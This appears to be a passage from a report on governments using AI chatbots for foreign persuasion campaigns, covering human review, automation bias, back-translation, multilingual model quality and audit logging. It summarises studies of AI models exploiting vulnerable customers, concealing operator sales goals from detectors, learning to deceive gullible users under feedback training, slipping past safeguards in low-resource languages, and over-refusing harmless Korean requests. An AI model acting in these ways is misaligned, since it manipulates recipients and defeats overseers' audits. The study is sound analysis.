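In the first experiment, the elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI without the advantages in speed and length. Software added a variable delay averaging 92 seconds to each reply, and the prompt asked for short messages.

The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to bring the running average closer to the target. Suppose the target was 51 words and the first 40% of conversations had averaged 60. The next day's prompt would ask for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / (1 − 0.4) = 45 words. The final average in the study was 55 words. An office that wanted short messages would probably also have to enforce the limit in software.

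The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). It tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI's effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, so the constrained AI kept about 9.7 points, or 70%, of that effect. Limiting the AI to human speed removed its advantage over the best human persuaders, but most of its value to a ministry would remain, because few ministries employ champion debaters and none could put one into thousands of conversations at once.

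The loss might be larger with audiences that start out opposed. The unconstrained AI led the human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the proposal (the 25th percentile of agreement) and by 3.7 points among those fairly in favour (the 75th). People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of the gap. But if the lead comes from how much the AI can say, making it say less should reduce its persuasive effect most among opponents, where its lead is largest.

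The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can say. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. The constraint lowered their ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

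The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five, yet they tied with an AI that made 12.

### How slowing an AI differs from reviewing it

The 4.2 points measure the effect of making the AI slower and briefer, not the effect of human oversight, since nobody reviewed the constrained AI's messages and all of them were sent. Real reviewers would also delete some content. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so deleting them without replacing them would probably reduce the persuasive effect further.

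In other respects 4.2 points is probably too high. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it didn't measure how persuasive a 294-word message would be if it arrived 92 seconds late. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, such a message should keep most of its effect, since waiting removes no claims. The delay also didn't drive participants away, as they stayed for 6.4 turns with the constrained AI and 6.5 with the unconstrained one. Review may not require cutting replies to a fifth of their length either, given that the experiments in *Just the Facts* halved them without a detectable loss.

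Delay itself could still make messages less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to evaluate claims and think of counterarguments, and a pause would restore some of that chance. Perhaps a public diplomacy office should not count the weaker effect as a loss.

The larger problem is that 92 seconds is too short for a real check. The constrained AI made about two claims per message, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need nearly four minutes. A full-length message, with five or six claims, would take more than 11. The researchers' platform ended any conversation in which either side was inactive for four minutes, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an 11-minute wait, let alone an overnight one. Participants were also paid to be there, unlike a fisherman who asks a question on his phone. He may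 have put to sea before the answer arrives, or he may be used to messages that sit unread until evening and not mind the wait. Measuring the effect of approval would require an experiment that varies length and delay separately and has reviewers stop the false claims.

### The hours that full review takes

Suppose a ministry wants a person to check every factual claim in 10,000 conversations, and each claim takes two minutes. The two minutes is an assumption, and an optimistic one for any claim that isn't in a file the reviewer already has open.

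| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 |
| Checking time per conversation | 74 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Checking time for 10,000 conversations | About 12,300 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Persuasive effect | 13.9 points | 9.7 points |
| Conversations checked in 4,000 hours | About 3,200 | 10,000 |

At 1,700 working hours a year, checking the unconstrained AI's claims would take seven full-time reviewers a year, and the constrained AI's would take a little over two. If each claim takes five minutes to check, both figures are two and a half times as high. They fall if the AI repeats claims, because a reviewer who has confirmed a rescue date once doesn't have to look it up again. In one campaign with one set of arguments, repetition might remove much of the 12,300 hours.

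The last row of the table shows why the 4.2-point difference matters less if reviewers' time limits the campaign. With 4,000 hours, the ministry can hold about 3,200 long conversations or 10,000 short ones. The short ones move each person less but produce more than twice as much opinion change in total (10,000 × 9.7 against 3,200 × 13.9). A ministry that had decided to check everything would therefore want the short messages even if it cared only about persuasion.

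Fully checking a constrained conversation still takes 24 minutes, while the median conversation in the experiments lasted 14. A ministry with good human persuaders could therefore use less staff time by having them hold the conversations than by checking the AI's. Drawing on police work, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues more generally that a reviewer can find an error in an AI's analysis only by knowing the right answer or working it out independently, so agencies can get the promised productivity only to the extent that they relax human oversight.

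That is too strong for persuasive messages, because confirming that a boat sank on a given night is easier than writing an argument around it, and the AI supplies skill and languages as well as labour. But it is about right for an office that wants every claim checked from scratch at the volume that made AI attractive.

The US military would also struggle to find reviewers. In 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had failed to staff its psychological operations units, according to The Intercept (2024). Reviewers would likely need the same skills as the people who write messages in those units.

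An office can reduce the work of review by checking a random sample, or by having reviewers read messages without looking anything up. At 240 words a minute, reading 10,000 full-length conversations takes about 1,300 hours, roughly a ninth of the time needed to check their claims. In practice, most approval would probably consist of reading alone, so it matters how many errors a reader catches.

### What reviewers catch

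Careless approval does more harm when the audience can't spot false claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that it mostly can't. The reviewer may therefore be the last person with any real chance of noticing them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Participants who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard accurate ones. Accuracy also varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less.

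People who review AI output are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. There seem to be no studies of this bias among officials who approve persuasive messages. The closest match is in medicine, where AI systems draft replies to patients and a doctor approves or edits each one before it is sent.

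Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors that the researchers had planted or selected. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use.

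If officials did no better than the doctors, and one message in ten contained an error, 67 of every 1,000 approved messages would still be wrong. The study was small, and the doctors may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient would suffer from a mistake. But a reviewer of a fairly accurate system might do worse than the doctors, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the study were faulty and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

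Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. A press officer who has approved a few hundred good messages is in much the same position as those radiologists after the first ten suggestions.

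The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and had reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did work like their own. This is a good reason to distrust the more alarming laboratory figures, but it doesn't apply to the two medical experiments, whose participants were experts doing familiar work.

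An approval queue would certainly put reviewers under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of such pressure on pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not raise the 7%, but it made the resulting estimates worse. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it is not comparable with the doctors' two thirds. The experts had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which people approving a finished draft never do.

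Much of the bias seems to come from the effort of correcting the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that requires one click to send a message but a completed form to reject it would encourage the same behaviour.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors, although its reviewers were AI models. Some were told that 3% of drafts were faulty when the true rate was 30%. Of 40 reviews under that false belief, 29 looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When reviewers knew the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure got through. Reviewers who looked up a line that exposed the error always corrected it, so the failure was in not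 looking, and a supplier's optimistic accuracy figure was enough to cause it. If people behave similarly, a ministry should measure the error rate itself before telling its reviewers what to expect.

### Whether checked drafts save time

Drafting with AI and checking by hand could still be faster than writing everything by hand. The US State Department has surveyed users of its chatbot, StateChat, which had more than 62,000 users by June 2026. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that the survey, run in August and September 2025, got 2,706 usable responses. Of regular users, 90% said they saved time, and the average saving was 1.6 hours per week per task.

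Some of those who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers. Others said that verifying the output took longer than doing the task by hand, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*.

The survey is weak evidence about approval. Staff chose whether to take part, which probably attracted people who like the tool, and the department says the results do not support statistical inference. The savings are also staff's own estimates, and *Counting the Bandages* points out that software developers in a study by the research organisation METR misjudged their own AI speed-up by about 40 percentage points. The survey also covers office work in general, much of which needs no line-by-line check because the reader is a colleague who can ask questions.

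Clinics have better records because their software logs what staff do. One live study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* examined 10,679 replies to patients. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The AI drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, which gave staff more to read.

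Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient conversations in which AI drafts often differed from what clinicians would write. The researchers conclude that editing a draft may take longer than writing the message, but they have not yet measured the time. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and guesses that drafts help substantially only when the doctor must change less than 30% of the text. Adapting the AI to individual physicians cut the editing by 26%.

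Short drafts again work better. It also helps to know which messages need an answer, because a ministry that let its system reply to every comment would be paying reviewers to read replies to people who didn't want one.

### The dispute over slow approval

Many people who run US military influence operations think approval already takes far too long. They often call the work PSYOP, a name that the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* is restoring in place of MISO.

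Colonel John Wilcox and colleagues open *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) with an operator who has waited more than 72 hours for legal review of a truthful exposé that is ready to publish. Meanwhile, a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime has reached three million views. They want to replace permissions with limits set beforehand, within which practitioners can act freely, and they want practitioners to treat inaction as a greater risk than imperfect action.

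Major Chris Pabon similarly argues in Small Wars Journal's *Deterrence in the South China Sea Fails Without Information Authority* (2026) that corps commanders and their Marine equivalents should be able to run information activities without asking the theatre headquarters each time. DefenseScoop also noted, in covering testimony to Congress by the head of US Special Operations Command in April 2025, that consulting other agencies can slow information campaigns.

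This argument has some merit. A correction that arrives after a riot does little good, and a three-day legal review doesn't necessarily make a truthful statement more accurate. But the evidence is thin. Both articles open with illustrative scenes, and neither measures how long approvals take or how much the delay reduces persuasion. Pabon's best real example is from 2023, when the Philippine Coast Guard quickly published evidence that a Chinese ship had aimed a laser at one of its vessels. The example shows the value of releasing good evidence fast, but not that anyone skipped a review to do so.

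The rule that inaction is riskier also assumes its conclusion. Inaction is sometimes riskier, but the Pentagon's clandestine campaign against China's Covid vaccine shows that a message can do more damage than silence. Pabon partly concedes this, writing that delegation "does not mean removing oversight" and that commanders would still act within policy limits.

Chris Stangle, who once commanded the Army's 4th Psychological Operations Group, argues in Peraton's *Speed, AI, and The Platform That Makes It Operational* (2026) that the military can move quickly and still require human approval. He blames the delay on dead time: nobody owns the request, offices handle it one after another, and it comes back because something is missing. In the proposed system, AI fills in the request within two hours and sends it to the legal, intelligence and other reviewers simultaneously. The reviewers have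 two hours to respond, and the commander decides within eight hours of the first alert. A human must approve every AI-generated message before it goes out.

Wilcox and colleagues partly agree with this diagnosis. They complain of "phantom doctrine", rules that staff officers impose although no policy requires them. If two hours of a 72-hour wait are spent on review, the military could cut most of the other 70 without reviewing anything less carefully. It should do that before it considers removing the approval requirement.

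The eight-hour figure should be treated with some caution because Stangle works for Peraton, a contractor that sells such a platform, and reports no results from using the design. The design also risks automation bias, since reviewers would receive requests in which AI had already scored the risks and flagged the legal problems, and they might check only what it flagged. Stangle expects each team member to handle 10 to 20 operations at once, while a whole team now manages three to five. Someone who divided an eight-hour day equally among 20 operations would have 24 minutes for each.

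Eight hours would be fast enough for the coastguard's first announcement to the fishing crews, but far too slow for a live reply to the man who writes that the coastguard turned a boat away in March. The ministry would need a reviewer on shift with the patrol logs at hand to answer him live, or it could have the system tell him that someone will look into it and write back tomorrow.

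## Why messages for foreign audiences are harder to check

To answer a foreign fisherman, a reviewer needs the patrol logs and must also be able to read his language. The official who reviews a campaign in 20 languages will know only two or three of them. For the rest, the official usually relies on back-translation, in which a second translator or program translates the text back into the official's language to compare with the original.

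### What back-translation hides

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fishing crews speak French and the ministry works in English. The official has approved the line "If you are in trouble, call us." An AI system could translate it in either of these ways:

| French message | Back into English | What a skipper would understand |
|---|---|---|
| Si tu as des ennuis, appelle-nous. | If you're in trouble, call us. | The tone people use with a child or a friend, about problems that might be with money or the police |
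| Si vous êtes en détresse, appelez-nous. | If you are in distress, call us. | A polite offer of help to a boat in danger |

The second version is better, but its back-translation differs from the original English, while the first version's matches it almost word for word. English has one word for "you", so the back-translation cannot show whether the French was familiar or polite, and the English "trouble" is as vague as "ennuis". An official who compared only the English texts would probably approve the first version, which is condescending.

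Translating a message back into English can also hide factual errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a French version of a medical exam question in which a 14-year-old boy becomes "cette patiente", a female patient. The phrase translates back as "this patient", so the error would disappear.

A back-translation can also hide mistakes in a translation by correcting them. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which covers farm machinery manuals, describes an early test in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back perfect. *Round-trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) makes the classic objection that a faithful back-translation does not guarantee that the first translation was faithful.

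Modern models seem to have less of this problem. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested round trips on idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of register. It concluded that current models are largely robust, because models told to translate faithfully tend to reproduce awkward phrasing rather than tidy it up. Part of its evidence, however, is that models rank in much the same order on these hard cases as on ordinary text, which makes round trips a good way to choose a translation system. But an official has to approve a particular message, and *INVAR-Agri* reports that round-trip scores match human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences.

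Experiments on people who cannot read the translation give mixed results. In one, back-translation (translating the text back into the writer's language) raised writers' confidence much more than the quality of their translations. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) describes how 52 English speakers used machine translation to write requests in Czech or Estonian. When back-translation was their only aid, their confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.59 across all conditions. Native speakers rated the resulting translations 4.24, compared with 4.19 across all conditions.

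Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, got a more favourable result. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share. Half were not. Back-translation improved people's judgements: those who had it were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Others, who saw a table of questions about the text answered once from the original and once from the back-translation, were right 77% of the time, though the difference between the two aids could be due to chance. Most participants were better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones, but an official approving messages has more need to catch the bad ones. The researchers made the bad translations by altering good ones, so the test probably covers changed facts better than a condescending tone.

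### How much models differ between languages

Models learn most from the languages with the most text. English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, while Fijian makes up about 0.0001%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely followed a language's share of the archive (correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share). The three researchers work for a translation company, which has an interest in such gaps, but they also found that the gaps are narrowing with each generation of models.

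Round-trip translations by Skorobogat and colleagues show how steeply quality can drop. Each text passed through four languages before returning to English, and another model then subtracted points for errors. A single critical error, such as an invented statement, failed the text. The table gives the share of texts that passed, grouped by how much training text exists for the languages in the chain.

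| Languages in the chain | Best model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Next best model |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource, such as Japanese and German | 97.0% | 89.8% |
| Medium-resource, such as Icelandic and Tamil | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Including low-resource, such as Hausa and Quechua | 59.2% | 32.0% |

A single translation would do better than a chain of four. But the best model passed only 40% of texts on the South American chain, which ran through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Models handle Portuguese and Spanish well, so most of the errors probably came from Quechua and Guarani. Across all the language groups combined, informal text, which would include a message written the way fishing crews talk, was the hardest kind. Models passed 31% of it on average, compared with 62% of texts that tested basic meaning.

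Factual accuracy also varies by language, even among the languages of rich countries. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) measured the share of tokens (words or parts of words) in five models' answers that had no support. The share was 7% to 17% in Danish and 1% to 7% in English, and Icelandic was also notably worse than English. Part of the gap may come from the detector, which may raise more false alarms in smaller languages. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) found that older models made up more in Hindi and Farsi conversations than in Mandarin ones.

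*HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions chosen to provoke errors. Claude Sonnet gave factually wrong answers to about 36% of them, and OpenAI's o3 to more than 80%. These figures do not show whether the models would have done better in English. Questions with a false premise misled every model, and sceptical audiences will often ask such questions in live replies, for example "Why did your coastguard sink that boat?" when no boat sank.

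The gap is now much smaller for safety behaviour, meaning whether a model refuses to produce harmful text such as threats. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated another early test with 13 models, most of them recent, in ten languages. They found that 24.5% of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some open models still had a large gap, up to 17 percentage points for a small Llama model, which matters to a ministry that wants to run an open model on its own computers to keep its drafts secret.

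*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that harmful requests in low-resource languages connect only weakly to what the models learned about safety in English. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model could pass a translated test and still fail on requests phrased the way local people phrase them. *LSR* (2026) reports that health, legal and government services in Nigeria and Ghana already use AI systems that nobody has tested for safety in the relevant languages.

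### Whether a model can judge what the official cannot read

A model that writes a language well may still be bad at proofreading it. This matters because an office without enough speakers of a language will be tempted to have a second model review the messages. Burkert and colleagues asked models to find grammatical errors in sentences that linguists had designed to be difficult. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the most common mistake was accepting an ungrammatical sentence.

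The most cited figure on the reliability of such judges comes from Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They gave five models identical content in different languages, 25 in all, and asked whether each answer was correct. The tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

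kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The low kappa scores make the verdicts look less consistent than they were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and when nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be low despite high agreement. On question answering, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers. Two of its verdicts would match by chance about 95% of the time, so its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96%. GPT-4o had the highest kappa of any model, 0.54, on summaries, but it wrongly rejected about a third of them.

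The more serious limitation is that a test with only correct answers can be used to measure a judge's false alarms but not its misses. An official who relies on the judge mainly needs to know how many bad messages it fails to flag.

Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing panels of three models with human reviewers who had marked harmful content in models' answers. Their measure, F1, is high only when a panel finds most of the harmful content and most of what it flags is harmful. The panel that did best in English scored 0.88 in English but 0.75 on Korean answers about Korean settings. A panel they chose using the Korean examples scored 0.86. Choosing a panel this way avoided most of the loss, but it required examples that Korean speakers had already labelled.

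Researchers often don't check AI judges against human verdicts or known answers where such checks are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as judges in languages other than English. Eight reported no such check, and three of those eight covered low-resource languages. None of the 33 covered an indigenous American or Pacific Island language. Translation and safety behaviour have clearly improved, but with so few checks it is hard to say whether judges are catching up.

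Even good benchmarks tend to leave out the hardest languages. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, which ruled out Kurdish because it has two standards and two scripts. They tested Arabic in its formal written form, which differs from the Arabic people speak. Both choices make the scores cleaner, but a government may want to reach people who write in a dialect.

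### Whether models know the audience

A message can be accurate and well translated and still rest on wrong assumptions about its readers. Manor (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Public Diplomacy*, argues that models learn mostly from English text and repeat its stereotypes, for example by describing countries in the Global South as violent and corrupt while leaving out violence in the United States or corruption in France. The values that models expressed in 2023 were also closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

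Manor nevertheless suggests that foreign ministries use models to gauge world opinion about their countries, because the models are trained on so much of what people write online. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the fact that the training text is mostly English. A model trained mostly on English can show a ministry what English speakers say about Nigeria, and perhaps what they think Nigerians believe. Manor's opinion article does not compare models' answers with surveys. A ministry could do this by having the model predict the results of a local survey without access to them. China's Huanyu Zhiying system, which simulates foreign publics, needs the same test for every country it is said to cover.

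Some evidence suggests that models fall short on local knowledge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a 2024 study in which models agreed less with human reviewers when answers depended on culturally specific points.

The country a request is set in also affects how a model behaves. When Lee and colleagues moved harmful requests from an American setting to a Korean one but kept them in English, all 14 models in their main test produced less harmful answers. Switching the language to Korean had a larger effect for most models. But models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. A model that writes a safety notice for a ministry in English might refuse to write it in Korean, and an official who tested only the English version would not know.

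Evidence on persuasion has a similar gap. Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments dealt with British politics, and Dalmiere and colleagues studied Americans. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also studied British adults, and found that AI conversations led some of the 14,779 participants to sign real petitions. A ministry can't tell from these studies how people elsewhere would respond to a foreign government.

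The effect on a foreign audience could be smaller, because people distrust the sender, or larger, because they know less about the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that political campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps, so text conversations are at least a realistic medium there. In the British experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. A government thinking of replacing leaflets with a chatbot should look for a replication in the target country that names the sender before counting on that gain.

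### Complaints that never arrive

A government is less likely to hear about false or insulting messages when it sends them abroad. At home, people complain to their representatives, newspapers cover the story, and some of those affected sue or vote for someone else. People abroad cannot vote the sender out, and they can rarely sue, because courts generally treat foreign governments as immune from lawsuits over their official acts. Someone who receives a covert message does not know whom to complain to. Recipients seldom notice false claims, and those who feel insulted may just stop reading, which looks the same in readership figures as a lack of interest.

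Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people receive a message with an error in it. If each person has a 1 in 50 chance of complaining, as might be the case at home, the chance that the ministry receives no complaints is about 2%. If each person abroad has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of complaining, that figure rises to 82%. A lack of complaints would then be good evidence that the messages were sound at home, but almost no evidence abroad.

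A ministry cannot rely on outsiders to find its mistakes. Foreign governments and journalists do complain, and they may be harsher critics than anyone at home. But a host government has its own interests, so it may protest against a true message about its fishing policy and ignore a false one that suits it. Outside researchers only sometimes expose covert campaigns.

### What the remedies cost

Using a native-speaking reviewer is the most direct way to deal with lost tone. cApStAn's *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* argues that back-translation gives clients an "illusory sense of control" because they need another back-translation to check any correction they ask for. A reviewer who knows the language can fix the text directly. cApStAn is a translation firm and benefits from this advice, but it is right about the extra round of back-translation.

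One reviewer per language may not be enough. When Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual people whether translations were safe to share, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45. The two people who labelled answers for Lee and colleagues reached 0.87, probably in part because they answered narrow yes-or-no questions. A ministry would do better to ask reviewers "Does this address the reader politely?" than "Is this acceptable?" The main cost is salaries, since two reviewers for each of 20 languages means 40 people, some of whom would have too few messages to fill their day.

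Embassies could have their existing local staff check messages, since they may know about the rumour on the docks as well as the grammar. This is cheaper than hiring reviewers, but it takes staff away from other work, and the case for it rests more on common sense than on experiments. An office worker in the capital may not know how fishing crews talk. Local staff may also hesitate to tell their employer that a message is offensive, and in a hostile country they could be in danger if the authorities linked them to a covert message.

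Independent translation, in which separate translators work on the same text and others compare the results, is the most thorough option. In *Reviewing translated scales*, Bennett calls back-translation the gold standard for questionnaires in which patients report on their health. But back-translation is one step in a slow and expensive process that also involves reviewers, clinicians and project managers. A ministry could afford this process for 50 sentences that a campaign reuses, but not for 20,000 tailored messages, so it would have to build messages from the checked sentences and give up much of the tailoring.

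Local test panels look like the best value, because they also make up for some of the missing complaints. The ministry would show a message to people like its intended readers and ask what it says, who they think sent it and whether anything in it is rude. Ki and colleagues paid their 73 American participants $415 in total, including bonuses, for sessions of about 15 minutes. Panels of 30 people in each of 20 languages would cost $3,000 a round at the same basic rate of $5 a person. Recruiting fishing crews would cost more than recruiting online workers, and someone would have to translate the answers.

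A panel can read only a sample of the messages and will miss most false claims, so it cannot replace a reviewer who has the patrol logs. It is also hard to use in a covert campaign, because any panel member might expose the operation.

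## What an audit needs when every recipient gets a different message

Local reviewers and test panels can read only some of the messages before they go out, so an audit afterwards has to cover the rest. To audit a leaflet campaign, an auditor needed only one copy, the size of the print run and a list of where the leaflets landed. An AI system that holds 10,000 conversations produces 10,000 different texts, and an auditor who reads one learns little about the others. The auditor also has to check whether the system treated some people worse than others, which is rarely a concern when everybody gets the same leaflet.

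### Harm that no single message shows

Suppose the coastguard's system tells most skippers how to call for help, but sends stories about drowned crews to skippers who have mentioned losing a relative at sea. It tells crews in one port that patrol boats inspect catches, but leaves this out in another port where the news made people hostile. Every message is true and polite, and a press officer would approve any of them. The harm comes from who got which message, and an auditor can see it only by comparing what different groups received.

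Models produce patterns of this kind without anyone asking for them. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write 1,320 short messages about energy and climate for American readers of different sexes, ages and regions. Islam then compared messages to men with messages to women, scoring how certain each one sounded:

certainty = (certain words − hedging words) / (certain words + hedging words)

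A message with three uses of "will" or "must" and one "might" scores 0.5 for certainty. All three models wrote with more certainty to men than to women. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, a gap too small to notice in a single message. Another run of 48 messages was too small to test for such differences. Islam's broader index of persuasive force is less convincing, because it appears to count the nouns "storms" and "trips" as forceful verbs.

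The patterns get more worrying when the system has a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated customer-service assistants and gave 15 models a sales goal that conflicted with each model's own recommendation. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. With no goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

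To measure targeting, the researchers counted how often replies used the customer's situation as leverage. They did this with and without the sales goal, both for customers who disclosed a problem and for matched customers who said the opposite:

targeting = (rise caused by the goal among vulnerable customers) − (rise caused by the goal among matched customers)

For example, if the sales goal raises the rate by 18 points among people who are short of money and by 8 points among people who are not, targeting is 10 points. For the nine open models, targeting was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Of the 15 models, 12 targeted at least one of the two. The choice of model matters a lot, since GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the sales goal and GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less than the matched statement. An auditor with only the replies to vulnerable customers could find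 individual bad lines but could not calculate targeting, which also requires the replies to the comparison group.

The models in the 2025 study *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* behaved similarly when they could see a person's weaknesses, even when pursuing harmless goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average guilt-tripping score rose from 0.70 to 1.28.

Training can also teach a model to target particular people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small Llama model trained on approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users in harmful behaviour such as drug use and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the untrained model. An influence office that retrained its system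 on the replies it received could get the same result without knowing it.

### The record to keep

An auditor can look for these patterns only if the office has kept the right records from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct most of those records later.

| What to keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including goals and any files the system reads | To tell an order from the model's own tendency |
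| Model version and settings | To rerun a message, and to know when the system changed |
| Sources the system used | To tell a fabrication from a mistake in the source |
| Audience data and the targeting rule | To see what the system knew about each person and who could have got which message |
| The full conversation, both sides | To judge a reply in the light of what the recipient had disclosed |
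| Edits and rejected drafts | To see what reviewers caught and what the office preferred |
| Name of the approver | To ask that person why, and to count how many messages he or she approved in an hour |
| Time of approval and sending | To find approvals that took four seconds, and errors that continued after a warning |
| Measured effect | To judge what the message, and any delay to it, was worth |

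The instructions given to the AI system may be the most valuable item for an audit. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether an operator's goal lay behind a sales push. The detectors worked well when the assistant pursued its goal openly, but when it was told to hide the goal, they scored 61% on open models and 53% on closed ones, where guessing would score 50%. Two human annotators did little better. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the score on closed models to 84%. Jiang and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule that would make operators register their goals so that an auditor can look them up. A government can do this for its own systems by saving every version of the instructions.

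A record this detailed can also endanger recipients. It describes their fears and grievances, and a hostile government that stole it could use it to find people who had talked to the system. The auditor needs to know that a recipient had lost a brother at sea but rarely needs the recipient's name, so the office could store names separately and delete them sooner. The office should also send a copy of each day's log to someone outside the office, because otherwise the people being audited could edit the evidence.

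### What a model's explanation is worth

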